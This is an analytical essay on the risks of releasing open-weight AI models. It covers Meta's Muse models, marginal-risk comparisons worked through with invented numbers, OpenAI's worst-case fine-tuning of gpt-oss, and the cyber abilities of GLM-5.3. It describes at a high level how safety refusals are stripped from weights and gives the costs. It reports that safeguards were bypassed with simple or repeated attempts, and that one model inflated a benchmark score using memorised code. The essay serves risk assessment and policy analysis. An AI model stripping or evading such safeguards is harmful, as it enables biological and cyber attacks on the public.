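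According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the model without safeguards probably reached the "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons. Meta then brought the risk down to "moderate or lower" with refusals, systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitoring of suspicious users over time. It released the model inside its own assistant and did not publish the weights. By Meta's assessment, a published copy without those protections could have returned to the "high risk" level.

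Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave a reason close to GovAI's in an interview with Bloomberg. Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy* reports that internal tests had flagged risks, particularly biological ones, that Meta could not safely contain in an open release. A company may also have commercial reasons to keep its best model private. Wang's reason is more striking because Meta could have made a marginal-risk argument for publishing. In its tests of the practical obstacles facing an attacker, one unnamed open model did at least as well as Muse Spark on two of the three measures, including the one for biological threats.

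In August 2026 Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a model of about 30 billion weights that runs on a good home computer. Meta trained it to imitate a larger model, Muse Spark, a method called distillation. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that a 6,500-word essay by Zuckerberg accompanied the launch. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta also promised to release the weights of a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks and to let its independent board approve the safety criteria for releases.

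The reasoning was partly the same as in 2024. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes Zuckerberg calling open models a "positive and important force" that gives people power and prevents its concentration. In a later interview covered in The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*, he argued that if one AI can hack systems, everyone should have an AI to protect theirs. But he also said Meta does not open everything it makes.

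In 2024 Zuckerberg had proposed comparing models with a search engine, but by 2026 Meta was comparing its model with other companies' open releases, which is a much easier standard for a capable model to meet. The model card, the technical description that accompanies the weights, is reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* and reports that Muse Glimmer is roughly level with other open models of its size on tests of chemistry and biology and weaker than larger open ones. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, for instance, it scored 37%, while the larger open model Kimi K3 scored 48%. Meta infers from these comparisons that Muse Glimmer is unlikely to enable new threats.

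Besides making the comparison, Meta ran Muse Glimmer through its tests of the practical obstacles an attacker would face, and rated the risk moderate or lower. For cyberattacks, it inferred the rating from the model being generally weaker than Muse Spark. The card does not mention testing a copy with the safeguards removed.

### One release measured three ways

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Suppose 10,000 people without special training each attempt the same kind of attack. With the internet alone, 10 would succeed. If they could also use closed models, whose safeguards block most but not all of the help, 14 would succeed. If they could also use the best existing open model with its refusals removed, 18 would succeed. A developer is considering whether to publish a somewhat better model. With that model available and its refusals also removed,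 20 would succeed.

| What attackers would otherwise have (all figures invented) | Successes without the release | Successes with it | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet alone | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| The internet and guarded closed models | 14 | 20 | 6 |
| The internet, closed models and existing open models | 18 | 20 | 2 |

The new model doubles the number of successful attacks when the baseline is the internet, and raises it by about a ninth when the baseline is existing open models. The model and the attackers are the same in every row, so two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the marginal risk is large.

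Defenders of release object that the first row counts help attackers can already get elsewhere as part of the new model's risk. This is a fair objection to using the row for a single release decision. But the row still measures how much AI as a whole has added to the danger, which a government might well want to know.

They object to the second row, arguing that closed models are less secure than they look. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, citing the attack by Qi and colleagues on GPT-3.5 Turbo. If better tricks for bypassing safeguards raised the 14 to 17, the new release would add only 3. But a host can also repair its safeguards, which would widen the difference again.

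The third row best describes one developer's choice today, because an attacker will use the best tool available and nobody can recall the existing models. Defenders add that withholding the model would prevent at most 2 successes in 10,000 while depriving every legitimate user of it. The third row also applies under NTIA's conditions for restricting weights, because the risk must be higher in all three comparisons.

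A small difference can still matter if the harm is great enough. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 50 people a year attempt the attack and each success kills 10,000 people. If the release adds two successes per 10,000 attempts, it would cause one extra attack per century on average, or 100 expected deaths a year. The benefits of the release might outweigh those deaths, but a low marginal risk is not enough to show that.

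### When small increments add up

The third row has a further problem, because each release changes the comparison for the next. Suppose five developers in turn publish slightly better models, each adding 2 successes, so that the total rises from 18 to 28. Each developer can truthfully say that its model added little. A rule allowing any release that adds no more than 3 would permit all five, but it would forbid a single release that added 10.

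NTIA partly recognized this danger, writing that its use of marginal risk "does not mean that it is wise" to distribute an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems exist. But its third condition compares future models with those already public, and it set no limit on how far total risk could rise through a series of releases.

One argument for the practice is that society adapts. Laboratories that make DNA to order may screen their customers better, and software companies may fix flaws faster. If such improvements prevented 2 successes after each release, the total would stay at 18. But if they would have happened anyway, the total would have fallen to 8 without the releases, so the five models would still account for 10 successes. Better defences offset the added risk only to the extent that the open models helped produce them. Kapoor and colleagues give reason to think that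 open models sometimes do help, since people can use them to build tools that find software flaws or detect disinformation.

A regulator could instead set a ceiling on the total. A ceiling of 24 would allow the first three releases and block the fourth. GovAI's fixed ability threshold works similarly. Defenders of release reply that the fourth developer's model is hardly more dangerous than the third's, which people can still download, so blocking the fourth gives little protection and rewards whoever published first. They also doubt that one developer's restraint achieves much if a competitor in another country publishes an equivalent model a few months later.

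Both replies are strong when one company is deciding alone, but weaker against a limit that every capable developer observes, because such a limit would prevent the later increments together. Kapoor and colleagues list coordination over when to release models among the problems their method can help identify but does not solve.

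## What tests without safeguards have found

A developer cannot measure a release's marginal risk, the danger it would add, by testing a model that still refuses requests. In a worst-case fine-tuning test, the developer removes the refusals from its own model, trains it for dangerous ability as a capable attacker might, and compares the result with the models attackers already have. The test is based on GovAI's premise that safeguards will be removed.

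OpenAI tested gpt-oss without safeguards before publishing it in August 2025. Until then, developers of open-weight models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025).

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The OpenAI team imagined an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They took the larger of the two gpt-oss models and first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general ability. They then trained it further in biology, using a web browser and biology questions, and in hacking, using a computer terminal and puzzles from hacking contests.

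They compared the altered models with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. The company had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety policy at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A score below o3's would therefore suggest that gpt-oss was below that level too.

For biology, the team used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model by tricking it. This treats the closed model's safeguards as worthless, which makes a release look less risky. The comparison with open-weight models does not have this weakness.

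In biology, removing the refusals made a large difference on one of the four internal tests, a set of open-ended questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%. The altered version still scored below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had created training data for that skill. It beat o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the other three. On four further tests, run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points more than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

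OpenAI had also cut several biology-related datasets by about half before pre-training gpt-oss. The cut made little visible difference, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without the cut. O'Brien and colleagues tried much stricter filtering, so this result is only weak evidence about what thorough filtering can do.

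The hacking results barely changed. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and the extra training raised its score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model failed every attack unless the team gave it hints. Most failures happened because the model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

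Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add a small amount of biological risk without substantially advancing what open models could do, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated those models and overstated gpt-oss's lead, which makes their conclusion about marginal risk somewhat safer. Their worst-case estimate is less secure because they used fairly little training data and simple tools. An attacker can also return to the same weights years later with better training methods, so the model may prove more capable than the 2025 tests found.

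The paper also warns developers to consider absolute risk, because small increments from successive releases can add up.

Thinking Machines Lab relied more heavily on the comparison with other open models when it assessed its two Inkling models in 2026. Since neither was among the most capable models available, it mainly asked whether publication would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and carried out a fine-tuning study to find the models' worst-case abilities. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, might make a harmful ability easier to use. Both models performed similarly to other open-weight models in the internal tests. The company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk, though how reassuring that is depends on how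 safe the existing models are.

### How far open models trail closed ones

By 2026, open-weight models had become much better at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

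The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, some suited to technically minded novices and others to experts with ten years' experience. The higher one comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI estimates that one of these, which has 32 steps, would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and they also lack the active defenders of a well-protected network. But it made no special effort to draw out the open models' abilities, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

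The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's cyber ability as equal to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

Safeguards hardly affected AISI's tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusal. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, found that GLM-5.2 may be harder to trick with prompts than other Chinese open models. It added that people who run such a model themselves can still circumvent its safeguards.

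AISI regards the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and repair flaws before anyone can download a comparable model. Anthropic tried to use it this way in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complex cyberattacks by itself, to trusted defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). AISI cautioned that its figures could not predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview's jump in ability. In August, Z.ai announced an open model that came close.

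### GLM-5.3

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai judged the model so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, while giving selected security partners controlled access. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of a model's weights.

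According to the same article, Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the last of these safeguards is stored in the weights.

Several organisations then measured the model's ability, with results that look inconsistent at first:

| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Finding and confirming known flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | Claude Mythos 5: 83.8% |
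| Z.ai | Turning flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | Claude Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, complete attacks only | 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Taking full control of open-source programs | 4% | Claude Mythos Preview: 6% |
| CAISI | ExploitBench, best of three tries with partial credit | 61.1% | Best US model: 100% |
| CAISI | ExploitGym | 9.4% | Best US model: 44.4% |

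The journalists Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's figures, and the blog post *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises the other two sets. Much of the apparent conflict comes from how the models were scored and which model GLM-5.3 was compared with. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with its own April model and found them nearly equal, while CAISI compared it with the best US model and found it clearly weaker. CAISI estimated an overall lag of about four months, roughly the time between the announcements of Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. In its September 17 assessment, CAISI also called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date".

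Releasing GLM-5.3 could still add significant risk even though it nearly equals Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had kept that model from the general public. Earlier open models are a better baseline for attackers' options, and GLM-5.3 added to those options. GLM-5.2 had scored zero on Anthropic's test of taking full control of programs. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). These comparisons may overstate how much GLM-5.3 added, since Moonshot AI had planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3, another strong Chinese model, by late July.

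Anthropic's researchers also tested the safeguards and got past them with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk points out that two of the three techniques require more control than Claude's users have. The comparison therefore partly reflects the difference between hosting a model and publishing it, not only how carefully each company trained its model to refuse.

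Anthropic spent about $4,400 in computing time to remove the refusals from the weights. The altered model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Anthropic estimates that a team that has done such work before would spend $1,200. Most attackers would not have to pay either sum, because modified copies appeared online within days of the release.

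Some dangerous tasks required no modification to the model. The security company Irregular gave the official version of GLM-5.3 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Much security work looks the same whether its purpose is attack or defence, so it is hard to train a model to refuse to help with attacks without losing its help with defence.

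In a separate test, Irregular had the model look for flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined, so a high score on this test may exaggerate its skill with unfamiliar software. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so this doesn't necessarily change the gap between open and closed models.

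### What attackers and defenders have gained

Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, disputed the alarm a week later in a post titled "The cyber risk discourse is broken". According to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Lambert noted that more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, and he thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

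Lambert's observation counts against predictions of immediate disaster. It is weaker evidence about how much the model has contributed to crime, because developers have no record of how people use privately run copies, and victims rarely learn which tools an attacker used. A month is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool and for investigators to trace an attack to it.

Benchmarks may miss part of the danger too. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most of the criminal economy does not depend on any single task, such as writing an exploit. Criminals break into networks, keep their access, spread to other machines and sell what they steal, and a private AI agent could help at many of these stages. If so, a model that is mediocre at building exploits could still be very useful to a gang. This is a forecast, and it needs evidence from actual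 attacks.

Defenders also benefit from these abilities. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes GLM-5.3 as a cheaper way for companies to look for hidden flaws, and reports that Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and a defender checking many systems would presumably see similar savings. Attackers save too, and they can exploit a flaw as soon as they find it, while a defender has to write a fix and get it installed.

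Whether open release favours defenders depends heavily on how quickly they can use the model. A two-week delay gives a few partners a head start but leaves little time to repair the world's software. An article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argues that governments should concentrate on strengthening public and private computer systems because keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". That is sensible advice about a model people have already downloaded, but it does not settle whether to publish the next one, since even a few months' delay can give defenders time to act.

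### The dispute over Chinese open models

The political argument had started before GLM-5.3. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Trump administration was considering ways to discourage US companies from using Chinese models, including cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchasing. The previous year, the Commerce Department had examined the stronger measure of putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have blocked American access to their technology without a licence.

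Many technology companies responded on July 24 with an open letter supporting open-weight models. Three days later, Anthropic published a reply from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He rejected a ban and agreed with much of the letter, including that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He argued that a ban on use by US businesses would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate US businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

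By Amodei's account, the letter said that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought the opposite at least as likely. He pointed out that open models are hard to guard, monitor and recall. His main example was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute.

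The two claims about safeguards are partly about different models. Researchers with the weights can study how refusals work and try to improve them, as they did in many of the tamper-resistance experiments. This may produce better safeguards for future models without making a published model's safeguards harder to remove.

Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release, with exemptions for weaker models from start-ups and universities. He wanted the tests, rather than prior assumptions, to determine whether open models carry more risk and whether developers can reduce it. His proposal fits the worst-case approach well if the tests include versions with the safeguards removed. Testing only the released version would be the mistake OpenAI tried to avoid with gpt-oss.

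Both camps had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free or cheap rivals threaten that business. Vonk makes this point about Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3, which ends by asking governments to test the model's successors. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect US AI companies from competition, but denied that this had ever been the aim. Companies that build products on open models, meanwhile, benefit when good ones are cheap. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called for more American open models, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). These interests are a reason to prefer measurements that outsiders can repeat. The US and Japanese government institutes support at least Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3's ability was a substantial advance for open models.

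### What the US government has done since

On August 4 the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for testing advanced models before release. US open-weight models are reportedly exempt (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). A report by the Chinese state news agency, *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (新华网, 2026), adds that the framework covers closed US models with the most advanced cyber abilities, which developers are asked to submit voluntarily. The government might review open models later if they make a breakthrough.

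This is an odd way to divide the models if the purpose is to prevent misuse, since only the developer of a closed model can strengthen its safeguards after release. The exemption makes more sense if officials expect US open models to remain well behind closed ones, but then a threshold based on ability would exempt them anyway.

The White House had still not published the framework by mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it is unclear, among other things, which models the framework covers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not placed Chinese developers of open-weight models on the Entity List by October 15. It describes a narrower approach that includes supporting American open models and restricting procurement.

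CAISI has continued to test Chinese models, which is close to the monitoring NTIA recommended in 2024, but testers can still have little time before the weights are released. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that Moonshot AI had first offered as a service, with the weights to follow within eleven days. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came out almost three weeks after Z.ai's two-week delay ended, when a finding of danger could help defenders prepare but could no longer keep the weights private.

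Amodei accepted that mandatory testing would have to be global to work. He thought China might cooperate at least on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons, since that would be in its own interest. Without such cooperation, the United States has less direct tools, such as export controls. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that these controls can still help if governments apply them at the right points.
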